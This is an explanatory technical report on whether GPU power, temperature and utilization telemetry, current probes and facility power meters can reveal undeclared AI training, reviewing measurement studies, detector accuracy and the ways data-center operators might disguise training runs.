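# Checking accelerator power, temperature and utilization readings against declared workloads

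## What do an accelerator's sensors report, and who wants to check them?

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large matrices. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centers, such as the A100, the H100 and the B200. An accelerator's power draw, temperature and memory traffic depend on the work it does, and the chip reports these quantities while it runs. A record of these readings over time is called telemetry. Several groups of researchers want to use telemetry to test declarations about what work the chips do. The operator, who runs the chips, makes the declaration, and the verifier, an outside party that does not take the operator's word for it, checks whether the readings fit.

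The verifier most wants to find undeclared large-scale training. To train a model, a chip repeatedly runs text or images forward through the network, works backward to find how each of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) contributed to the error, and changes the parameters slightly. Inference uses the finished model to produce output without changing the parameters. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. One proposed treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP altogether. An H100 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, so one chip would need about 79 years to reach that limit, and a thousand chips would need about a month.

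### The nine counters

Software can read the sensors on NVIDIA's chips through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a set of functions that comes with the GPU's driver. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these values once a second on nine models of GPU. Reading them does not measurably slow the chip, and none of them reveals a model's parameters, training data or code.

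The first, GPU utilization, is the percentage of time over the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025). A kernel is a single routine that the host computer sends to the GPU, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. The name is misleading because a kernel that uses one small part of the chip gives a reading of 100 percent, as does one that saturates the whole chip. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) describes a test load, built for another purpose, that ran the same arithmetic on 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the multiprocessors (the parallel blocks of arithmetic units) of an RTX 3090 gaming card. Power rose in clear steps, but by NVIDIA's definition, utilization would have been 100 percent at every step.

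Memory utilization has the same flaw. It is the share of time in which the GPU's memory was being read or written, so it is a poor measure of how much data moved. Memory used is the number of allocated bytes. It doesn't show what those bytes hold, and a program can allocate memory that it never fills.

Power draw matters most here because a verifier can also measure it from outside. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a page of the library's documentation, the power reading covers the GPU and its associated circuitry, such as memory, and on most recent chips it is an average over one second. The average hides any rise and fall within that second. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external measuring tool, lists averaging and low sampling rates as the persistent problems with power readings from vendors' interfaces.

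Yang and colleagues tested the power readings of more than 70 GPUs. They found an error of roughly 5 percent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt H100, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy as within 5 watts. The error is nearly constant for a given board, so readings can safely be compared between jobs on one chip but not between chips. The tests also showed that on the A100, and on the H100 when software requests the "instant" value, each reading averages power over 25 milliseconds but updates only every 100, so what the chip does in the other 75 milliseconds doesn't affect the reading. On an A100, one short program gave readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the 25-millisecond window fell.

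Temperature lags behind power because metal takes time to warm, and it also depends on airflow and room temperature. The two clock readings give the current speeds of the multiprocessors and the memory in megahertz. These speeds partly reflect settings. The chip's power management lowers them when the board reaches its power limit, and an administrator can lock them manually.

The last two counters measure traffic into and out of the GPU over PCIe, the link to the rest of the server. NVIDIA computes each from a count of bytes over 20 milliseconds, so a monitor that reads them once a second covers only a fiftieth of the time. In multi-GPU servers, the chips can also exchange data over NVLink, a separate connection that none of the nine counters measures directly. Rahman and Tajdari point out that NVIDIA's data-center tools offer further counters for NVLink and for the activity of the matrix-multiplication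 units, and that these would help.

None of the nine readings counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the quantity the rules would limit, so a verifier can only infer FLOP from them.

### From the sensor to the verifier

A power reading begins at a shunt resistor on the GPU's circuit board, a component with a small, known resistance. All the current from the supply cable passes through it. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across the resistor, which gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power in watts. Code that NVIDIA does not publish, somewhere between the GPU's firmware (the manufacturer's built-in software) and the driver on the host computer, then averages the raw values. A monitoring program reads the result through NVML and sends it over a network to the verifier.

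NVIDIA designs the resistor circuit, the firmware and the driver. Once the board is in the operator's building, though, the operator can reach the resistor, chooses the driver version, and runs the host computer, the monitoring program and the local network. This control can affect the readings even when nobody is cheating. Yang and colleagues found that the RTX 3090's standard power reading was a one-second average under older drivers, a 100-millisecond average under driver version 530, and a one-second average again under later versions, although the sensor hadn't changed. Some gamers already tamper with the shunt resistor to push a card past its power limit.

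Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on hardware protections: the operator cannot alter the route from counter to monitor, each reading is cryptographically signed in transit, and a start-up check confirms that the monitoring program is genuine. Without these protections, an operator could return invented numbers or replay old ones.

The verifier can also bring its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded the current's magnetic field. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, placed the meter farther from the chip, on the supply of a rack or a whole facility, though so far only in simulation.

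| Observation point | What the instrument measures | How often | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Nine values for one chip, including average power | Once a second in the tests by Rahman and Tajdari | Operator |
| Current probe | Changes in the current through one chip's power cable | 10 million times a second | Verifier |
| Facility meter | Total power of a rack, hall or building | At least twice a second; 20 times in most of the simulations | Verifier |

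The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 cycles per second and doesn't measure steady current, so it cannot supply an average in watts. A facility meter can, but only for all the jobs behind it combined. A facility meter also costs less. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that one sensor for every data-center chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, while one per rack would take far fewer but leave larger error bars.

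### Tenants and operators

How much the ownership column matters depends on who might cheat. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two cases.

In the easier case, the suspect is a cloud tenant, a customer who rents GPUs and wants to disguise training as something else. The tenant controls the programs it runs, but not the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) or the hardware. The cloud provider reads the counters, so the tenant can change the work but can't tamper with the readings. Some proposals give cloud providers this role, as record keepers for a regulator. One worry is that a customer could split a training run across several providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. To catch this, every provider must be able to recognize training on its own machines.

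Checking is harder when the suspect is the operator, which owns the hardware and the whole software stack. Like a tenant, the operator can schedule and reshape the real work until its physical traces look innocent. It can also leave the work unchanged and falsify the readings. A verifier can counter falsified readings by using its own probe or meter, but even an accurate instrument will record innocent-looking traces if the operator has reshaped the work.

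### The proposals behind the check

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave an early and detailed design for monitoring training, intended for a government overseeing companies or states overseeing each other. It assumed a party that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply, which helps the verifier considerably because such a party would not simply unplug the monitor. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in memory, the developer would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would check that the two match for a sample of chips. Tracking the chip supply chain would address unregistered machines. The design does not use power readings. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lack the security features it needs and might never get them. Much of the appeal of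 measuring power is that it can be done on those chips too.

Two years later, Baker and colleagues wrote that a verifier must confirm both that declared computing is what the operator says it is and that there is no undeclared computing. They described six largely independent ways to do this, from security features on the chip to whistleblower programs. One of the six uses analog sensors such as power meters for what they call compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computation took place and checks whether the declared jobs explain nearly all of it. Warning signs would be declared jobs that run slower than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs need, or physical traces that differ from what the jobs should produce.

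They think much less of the simpler idea of using power readings to tell training from inference. They class it as a supplement, too coarse to complete any part of the job alone, because many rules would permit some kinds of training and forbid others.

Telling training from inference matters more under a treaty that bans large training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while existing models stay in use. They write that monitoring chips under such a treaty starts with telling inference from training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to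 reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors. Four call for both on-chip and off-chip verification, the latter of which includes network monitoring as well as power monitoring. Two of those four share a lead author. The experimental work also involves a small circle of people. Baker and Kulp each co-wrote one of the measurement papers above, and Rahman works at the institute that published the treaty draft. That is no reason to distrust the numbers, but few outsiders have yet tried to prove them wrong.

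### Scoring a detector

A detector classifies short stretches of readings, called windows. Suppose a test contains 200 windows of training and 1,000 windows of permitted work, and the detector flags 190 of the training windows and 20 of the permitted ones. Its detection rate is 190 out of 200, or 95 percent, and its false-positive rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2 percent.

Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold for raising a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work, so a detection rate means very little without its false-positive rate. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to want a low threshold and a cloud company to want a high one. Kimpson and colleagues treat the choice as a formal hypothesis test. They assume the facility is running its declared workload, set the false-alarm rate they will tolerate, and then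 ask how much training the meter detects.

The probability that a flagged window was training depends on how common training is, as well as on these two rates. In the test above, 190 of the 210 flags were right, about 90 percent. In a data center where one window in a hundred is training, the same detector, with the same two rates, would flag 95 of the 100 training windows in every 10,000 and 198 of the 9,900 others, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. Published figures for precision, the share of flags that are correct, come from collections with plenty of training in them, such as Rahman and Tajdari's, where 867 of the 1,404 recorded runs were training.

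A detector's miss rate per window can differ from its miss rate per run. A run large enough to matter lasts weeks and fills many thousands of windows, so a detector that misses half of them could still easily catch the run, but only if the misses are more or less random. A disguise that works because of how the whole job is built will tend to work in every window.

The last term is the held-out strategy test, which measures how well a detector catches a kind of disguise it wasn't trained on. Suppose the 200 training windows come from four kinds of disguise, 50 windows each, and the detector learned from examples of all four before it scored its 95 percent. If it is retrained on only three kinds and then flags 30 of the 50 windows from the fourth, its detection rate on the held-out strategy is 60 percent. That figure is a better guide than the 95 percent to how the detector would do when an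 operator invents a new disguise. Rahman and Tajdari ran this test across 20 families of disguise, and Gargiulo and Kulp across four. The test is still easier than facing a real adversary, because the same small team devised both the held-out disguise and the ones used for training.

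## Why does training draw power differently from other work?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train one, the chips repeat a cycle called a step many thousands of times, each time on a large batch of tokens. A step has up to four phases, and each loads the hardware differently.

At any moment, one of three things usually limits a chip: how fast it can do arithmetic, how fast it can move data in and out of its memory, or how fast it can exchange data with other chips. An H100 can do roughly 300 FLOP on 16-bit numbers in the time it needs to read one byte from memory. Work therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy if its arithmetic intensity, the ratio of FLOP to bytes moved, is above about 300. Otherwise the units sit idle part of the time while data arrives.

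### One training step

In the forward pass, the chip runs tokens through the model to get its predictions. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. If the chip processes *n* tokens together and each parameter takes two bytes, it does 2*n* FLOP for every two bytes of parameters it reads, so the arithmetic intensity is about *n* FLOP per byte. A training batch usually gives each chip thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic limits the forward pass and power stays close to the chip's maximum.

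The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP per parameter per token. One multiplication and addition carries the error back to the previous layer, and another contributes to the parameter's gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to that parameter. Arithmetic again limits speed, so power stays high, while the chip also reads back intermediate results saved during the forward pass.

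In a large run, different chips process different text, so they have to average their gradients before updating the model. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model come to 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The links between chips limit the speed of this exchange, and power falls because the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Engineers send the gradients of finished layers while the backward pass is still running, so power drops only during the part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with computation. The exchange usually runs as a kernel on the GPU, so GPU utilization can read 100 percent throughout the drop.

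The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Common optimizers keep two running averages for every parameter, and reading and rewriting all of these takes more than a byte of memory traffic per FLOP. Memory traffic peaks during this step, and power dips. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a fairly flat current on their single H200 through the forward and backward passes, then a brief, deep drop at the update. They expect memory bandwidth is the reason. The phases differed most in fluctuations slower than 200 cycles per second.

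### Inference, idling and scientific computing

Inference on a language model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt in a forward pass over many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits it and power is high. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, so *n* is only the number of requests the chip is serving together. With ten requests, the arithmetic intensity is about 10. The chip must also reread each conversation's stored intermediate results, which requests can't share. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits decode.

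Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which prefill draws more power than decode. A busy service mixes the two, and requests join and leave the batch at every decode step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model the service's power as irregular fluctuation without a fixed frequency, but they haven't checked that model against measured traces.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, about a tenth of the chip's 700-watt rating. Scientific computing can draw almost any amount of power between idle and the maximum. The same team measured 696 watts per chip while running HPL, a supercomputer benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. HPL, like AI, consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Simulations that move more data for each calculation leave the arithmetic units waiting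 for data, as decode does.

### Does the extra energy give training away?

Training on a token takes 6 FLOP per parameter, compared with 2 for a forward pass alone. Rahman and Tajdari argue that three times the arithmetic needs about three times the energy, so an operator can change when the energy is used, or train less, but can't avoid using it without giving up the parameter updates. They speculate that energy will become more important to detectors as operators learn to disguise other signs.

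A power meter measures joules per second, so the reading doesn't triple just because training takes three times as much computation per token as reading does. Suppose a cluster of H100s runs a 70-billion-parameter model, with each chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Reading a token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the cluster reads about 2,900 tokens per second per chip. Training on a token takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so it trains on about 950. Each chip is equally busy in both cases and draws about the same power.

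Total energy use over weeks would reveal training only if the verifier compared it with what the declared work should have used, a method called compute accounting. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 490 megawatt-hours on H100s that each run at about 400 teraFLOP per second and draw 700 watts. Ten thousand such chips use that much in three days, whether they are training or serving customers.

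The ratio is also less dependable than it looks, because it counts only FLOP, while decode spends much of its time waiting for memory. Four H100s can together read about 13 terabytes per second, so they need about 10 milliseconds to read the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. If they are serving one request, each read produces one token. Training on a token would take the same chips about a quarter of a millisecond. By this rough count, generating a token takes longer than training on one when the chips are serving fewer than about 40 requests at a time. If decode drew only half as much power as training, it would still use more energy per token below about 20 requests.

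Measurements confirm that the power levels of training and other work overlap. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. They trained the image classifier ResNet with small and large batches of images, and trained the language model Llama2-13b to answer questions about pictures. For comparison, they ran GPU Burn, a stress test that multiplies matrices without training a model.

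| Work on the eight-GPU server | Median power | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | not reported |
| Training ResNet, 512 images per batch | 4.68 kW | 36% |
| Training ResNet, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 kW | 77% |
| Training Llama2-13b | 7.92 kW | 93% |
| GPU Burn | 7.97 kW | 100% |

The stress test drew as much power as the language model. The two ResNet runs trained the same network on the same images, but their power draw differed by more than 1.5 kilowatts because of batch size alone. A threshold low enough to catch the smaller run would also flag nearly any busy server.

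Inference can draw about as much power as training. Vercellino and colleagues used servers with four H100s each, rated at 3.52 kilowatts including the ordinary processors. The power draw of a server running Llama-3 70B had levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts by the time it was receiving 25 requests per second. Training the image generator Stable Diffusion on the same kind of server peaked at about 3 kilowatts.

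Vercellino and colleagues then used their recordings to simulate whole facilities for a year. With every server occupied, a facility for training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) reached 73 percent of its rated power, and an inference facility reached 80 percent. Patel and colleagues had found the opposite order in Microsoft's data centers, where training left about 3 percent of the available power unused at its peaks and inference left about 21 percent. The recordings used for the simulated training facility included some inefficient jobs, one of which gave each GPU a single example at a time. So the order depends on how well each job uses the hardware, and a verifier can't assume that the facility drawing more of its power capacity is the one doing the training.

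### Why one reading is not enough

Arithmetic intensity does not always distinguish training from other work, though it looks like a better test than power because it describes the kind of work and not just the amount. Rahman and Tajdari ran training jobs on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 for ordinary servers, to find the range of intensities that training occupies. They then ran 286 configurations of other work, chosen to probe the difficult cases, and 101 of them (35.3 percent) fell inside that range.

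The largest group, with 115 configurations, was prefill on versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Prefill in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly. This is expected because the backward pass uses the same kind of matrix multiplications as the forward pass, and both prefill and training process many tokens at once. Image classifiers (95 configurations) entered the range when they processed enough images at once. Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were inside it with a single image. Only decode, with 30 configurations, stayed clearly outside the range, because its memory traffic kept the intensity low.

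The 35.3 percent can't be read as a false-positive rate for real data centers, because Rahman and Tajdari sought corner cases, the language models were tiny by current standards, and the training jobs that set the range used 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large runs mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A different selection of workloads would change the percentage, but it wouldn't remove the overlap between prefill and training, which follows from the arithmetic. None of the nine NVML counters measures arithmetic intensity directly.

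Training differs from other work in the order of events. A training job runs an optimizer update at regular intervals, and in a cluster it also stops to exchange gradients. Inference does neither, and its load depends on when requests arrive. Detectors therefore look for patterns over time, such as a repeating dip in power, and those patterns depend heavily on how many chips work together.

### From one chip to a cluster

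A chip that trains alone has no gradients to exchange, so the optimizer update is the only break in its work. Kimpson and colleagues read the power of a single, fully loaded A100 through NVML and found that its draw of about 370 watts varied with the training steps by only a few watts, or roughly 0.4 percent of the board's power. This seems to conflict with the deep dip that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. The instruments probably explain much of the difference, since the probe can capture a short dip in full, while NVML's averaging and the gaps between its readings may hide it.

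Every chip in a cluster has to wait for the slowest one before a training step can finish, so thousands of chips compute together and then pause together. The usual figure for the resulting drop in power is 30 percent. It comes from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies whether AI data centers could set off oscillations in the electricity grid. In the model, a training step takes about a second, the chips compute for 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by an average of 30 percent for the rest. Ko and Zhu took the 30 percent from Patel and colleagues.

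*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, describes a much larger drop, with H100 power falling by 80 percent within milliseconds when the GPUs start to communicate. A job on 50,000 GPUs might then swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The size of the drop depends mostly on how much of the communication engineers have managed to overlap with computation. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that measured swings also vary in frequency, from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

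Synchronization matters so much because it keeps the chips' power swings from canceling out. If 10,000 chips each swing by 200 watts in step, the total swings by 2 megawatts. If each chip follows its own timing, most of the swings cancel and the total typically fluctuates by about 20 kilowatts, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of their number. For the same reason, a facility's total power draw looks smooth during inference, provided that it runs many independent copies of the model.

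*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares power records from training runs on one to 64 servers. Power for the language models followed a square wave, with drops that occurred on all the servers at once. The servers reported only about every two seconds, too slowly to resolve a one-second rhythm, so the recorded drops must be slower pauses, perhaps for loading data or saving results. Power stayed flat for ResNet even on eight servers, much as it does for physical simulations, probably because the network had only 26 million parameters. Its gradients came to around 100 megabytes, which the chips could exchange quickly.

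Operators also have good reason to remove the rhythm, because large power swings strain the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that runs alongside the training job and draws up to 800 watts to even out the load. On a region-scale cluster, it removed the training pulses completely. The power supply in *EasyRider* evens out the load in hardware, spreading each jump over thirty seconds or more. A meter upstream of either one would record a much smoother load, even though neither is meant to hide anything from inspectors. A strong rhythm is therefore good evidence of synchronized work, but a facility with a flat trace may still be training.

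### LoRA, reinforcement learning and loosely synchronized runs

Everything so far assumes that the job updates all of a model's parameters, in lockstep, on text that already exists. Plenty of training doesn't.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The error must still be propagated back through the frozen parameters, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but no gradients are computed for those parameters themselves. LoRA therefore takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, or twice the compute of a forward pass instead of three times. The optimizer update shrinks far more because it covers only the added parameters. On a single chip, this removes much of the most recognizable feature of training, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that a form of LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest disguise to detect of those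 they tried.

LoRA fine-tuning can be surprisingly conspicuous in a cluster's power readings. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B with LoRA on up to 16 servers, measured power ten times a second, and saw rapid fluctuations that grew as they added servers. Their software divided the model among all the chips and kept some of its data in the host computers' memory, so the chips had to keep fetching data. In the records Newkirk and colleagues analyzed, a LoRA run on 64 servers averaged 5.91 kilowatts per server, with a standard deviation of 1.52. Full training of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, also on 64 servers, averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server, with a standard deviation of 0.73. The LoRA run lasted about two minutes, so its start-up accounts for part of that variation. Still, how a job divides the model among chips seems to matter as much for its power trace as the number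 of parameters it trains.

Gradient accumulation is a milder variation in which the chip processes several small batches and adds up their gradients before each update. The exchange and the update therefore happen less often, which slows the rhythm of the power draw.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify as training or inference. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training step then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so most of the arithmetic may still be training. But decode is so inefficient that generation can take up most of the time, and during that time the chips are running ordinary inference. Some systems use separate chips for generation and training. The generating chips never run a backward pass, so their power traces would look like inference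 even though their answers feed a training run. The rules have to define whether such chips count as training, because sensor readings can't settle it.

Vercellino, Newkirk, Latif and their colleagues measured no reinforcement learning, and neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list any among their workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decoding, so their detector has not been tested on the phase that would take up most of a reinforcement learning run. The nearest measured case is a Stable Diffusion job that Vercellino and colleagues ran on 16 servers. The job paused training at intervals to generate test images, and its power moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, with the widest swings during image generation. The power of a job that alternates between generating and updating may therefore rise and fall in a slow, quite visible pattern, if the same chips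 do both.

Loosely synchronized training divides the chips into groups. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps hundreds, before the groups combine their results. Operators use it mainly to train across slow connections, such as those between distant sites. Chips within a group still exchange gradients at every step and stay synchronized, but the groups drift out of sync with one another. If power drops by 30 percent in each of 16 equal groups and their timing is independent, total power typically swings by about 7.5 percent.

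The separate rhythms don't vanish entirely. When Ko and Zhu replaced part of one large run with several smaller jobs, the simulated grid responded less at around 1 cycle per second but more near 0.5 and 1.8. The multi-server runs that Vercellino and Newkirk and their colleagues describe were all synchronized, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test training without synchronized steps. For that kind of training, the meter's position would matter a great deal, because a meter on one group's racks would still record the full size of that group's power swings.

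## How well do the chip's own counters identify training?

The idea of identifying a job from hardware readings comes from computer security and supercomputing. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) tried to detect programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. HPC here stands for hardware performance counters, which count events such as memory accesses inside an ordinary processor. On two laptops, their classifier almost perfectly separated the mining of eleven cryptocurrencies from eleven other tasks, including games and video calls. Five seconds of readings were enough, but profiles from one type of processor did not work on another. Gangwal and colleagues assumed that a miner wants as much profit as possible, so would not slow the mining down to hide it.

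In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from seven GPU sensors for 3,430 labeled jobs and invited others to classify them. Their best method was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It identified the right neural network out of 26 in 93 percent of cases, using one minute of readings from the middle of a job. With readings from the first minute, the best method was right in only 83 percent of cases, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network. Every labeled job was a training job, so the results show only that the readings can distinguish one training job from another. The challenge did not test whether classifiers can tell machine learning from other work, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that they can.

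More detailed counters exist, but reading them slows the workload. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for debugging individual kernels, to oversee inference. The paper's code (sept-usc, *Wave*) checks whether a model in use is no smaller, or no larger, than its provider claims. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. A verifier might use it for spot checks, but it is too slow for continuous use in a data center.

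Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, points out that the earlier studies of power signatures on supercomputers assumed that the operator hides nothing. Rahman and Tajdari dropped that assumption in work presented at a 2026 machine learning workshop. They built a classifier on the nine NVML counters, then tried to defeat it over five rounds.

### The recordings

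Rahman and Tajdari ran about 150 different programs on the nine GPU models, most of them several times. Six of the models are data-center chips, and the other three come from a laptop, a desktop and a rented machine with gaming cards.

| Kind of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Small image and language models, LoRA, and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several chips |
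| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, plus some image and speech models |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle chips |

The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes, whereas a large training run lasts weeks. Much of the data in such short recordings comes from the start of the job, when the program loads the model and allocates memory. Some of the classifier's inputs describe how memory fills during the first 30 seconds, and a verifier who began monitoring in the middle of a long run would miss that period.

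### From readings to a verdict

The classifier usually works on 30-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. Each window holds 30 readings of each counter, one per second, and a program condenses them into 166 numbers, or features.

Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the mean, the minimum and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a counter's readings match its readings 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. If a job's power dips every ten seconds, the autocorrelation at ten seconds will be high. The remaining features include the ratio of power to utilization, the trend in memory use, and how often the chip switches between busy and idle.

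A random forest of 400 decision trees uses the features to classify each window. Each tree applies a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than 5 percent or whether memory use was rising. A window follows one path through the tests, and the tree classifies it by the kinds of work that followed the same path in the training data. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples and do badly on new ones, so the training procedure gives each tree a different random sample of windows and limits each test to about a dozen randomly chosen features. The trees then make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when their outputs are averaged. The average also estimates the probability that the workload is training, so a verifier can change the threshold for raising a flag without retraining the forest.

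Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight for each. It was 89.8 percent accurate, compared with 98.2 percent for the forest. Much of the useful information must therefore be in combinations of features, such as steady power with rising memory use.

The version meant for practical use makes the decision in two stages, each with its own forest. The first forest uses all the features to separate machine learning from everything else. If the window looks like machine learning, the second forest separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, such as means, minimums and maximums.

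The absolute levels would help the forest on the recorded data, but for the wrong reasons. A big chip draws more power than a small one whatever it is doing, so the forest could learn which chips and models happened to be training in the collection. An evader could also imitate a level fairly easily, for example by holding a chip's power draw at a value typical of inference. Relative measures avoid the chip-size problem. For example, power that varies by 35 watts around 350 and power that varies by 70 watts around 700 both have a coefficient of variation of 10 percent.

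### Accuracy on familiar work

The classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of windows when the data from all nine GPU models were pooled. It flagged 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and 3.06 percent of the permitted windows (about one in 33).

Rahman and Tajdari never tested a classifier on a run it had been trained on. But they ran most programs more than once, so the training data often included another run of the same program. When they held out every run of one ordinary program at a time and trained only on the other ordinary programs, average accuracy was 97.6 percent. That figure is a better guide to how the method would handle honest work that was not in its training data.

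The 98.2 percent figure describes a classifier that has already learned from examples of the disguises it faces, although the paper presents it as a baseline for ordinary, undisguised work. The figure covers 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones.

The false positives are harder to explain. All the permitted runs were ordinary work, so the 3.06 percent false positive rate comes entirely from undisguised jobs. Yet Rahman and Tajdari also report 100 percent accuracy on new, undisguised runs on all nine GPU models. The 100 percent may count whole runs instead of windows, or it may come from a classifier trained without disguised runs. In the second case, training the classifier to catch disguises would have added about three false alarms per hundred permitted windows.

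The length of the window hardly affected accuracy, which was 98.15 percent with 5-second windows and between 98.2 and 99.0 percent with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor could raise an alert within 15 seconds.

On Rahman and Tajdari's data, a few seconds of levels, spreads and ratios seem to have been nearly enough to identify training, although they argue that patterns over time are essential because arithmetic intensity alone can't separate training from prefill. A 5-second window holds five readings of each counter, too few to contain a pattern that repeats every five, ten or twenty seconds. One reading per second also can't trace the roughly one-second rhythm of a large training run. Levels, spreads and ratios are the properties an evader can change most easily, so high accuracy on ordinary work doesn't guarantee that a disguise will fail.

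### GPU models the classifier had not seen

A regulator can't collect recordings from every chip before it goes on sale, so the classifier has to work on chips it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by training it on eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth, for each of the nine in turn, apparently with undisguised work only. Accuracy was 100 percent for every model except the B200, for which they give 99.80 percent in a table and 99.4 percent in the text. The table is probably right, because nothing in that column matches 99.4 percent, while the neighboring column, which covers a different test, has 99.43 percent for an H100.

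The classifier was often more accurate on a GPU model that was missing from its training data than on one that was included. It reached 95.14 percent accuracy on the laptop's RTX 4050 when trained only on other runs from that chip, and 100 percent when trained on the other eight GPU models instead. The larger collection provided more examples and probably included many of the same programs running on different hardware. The test therefore shows that the classifier can work on a new chip, but it is weaker evidence that it can identify new programs. Most of the data-center chips also had a similar chip in the training data, since the collection included two versions of the A100 and two of the H100.

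Accuracy depends heavily on the variety of chips in the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on one data-center chip model was still more than 90 percent accurate on others, but one trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-center chips, which is worse than guessing.

The related workshop paper *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tests a detector across language models instead of chips. The detector used only power readings and learned only from Llama training runs. It recognized Qwen training as similar, but inference was much less similar, as was training the image classifier ResNet-50. Training BERT, an older and smaller language model, fell near the boundary. Language-model training thus seems to have a recognizable pattern, but a verifier can't assume that every kind of training shares it.

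### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari first played the evader and devised new disguises that targeted the current classifier's weaknesses. They then played the monitor and added recordings of those disguises, and sometimes new features, to the training data. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise in its training data. The table gives detection rates for three harder tests.

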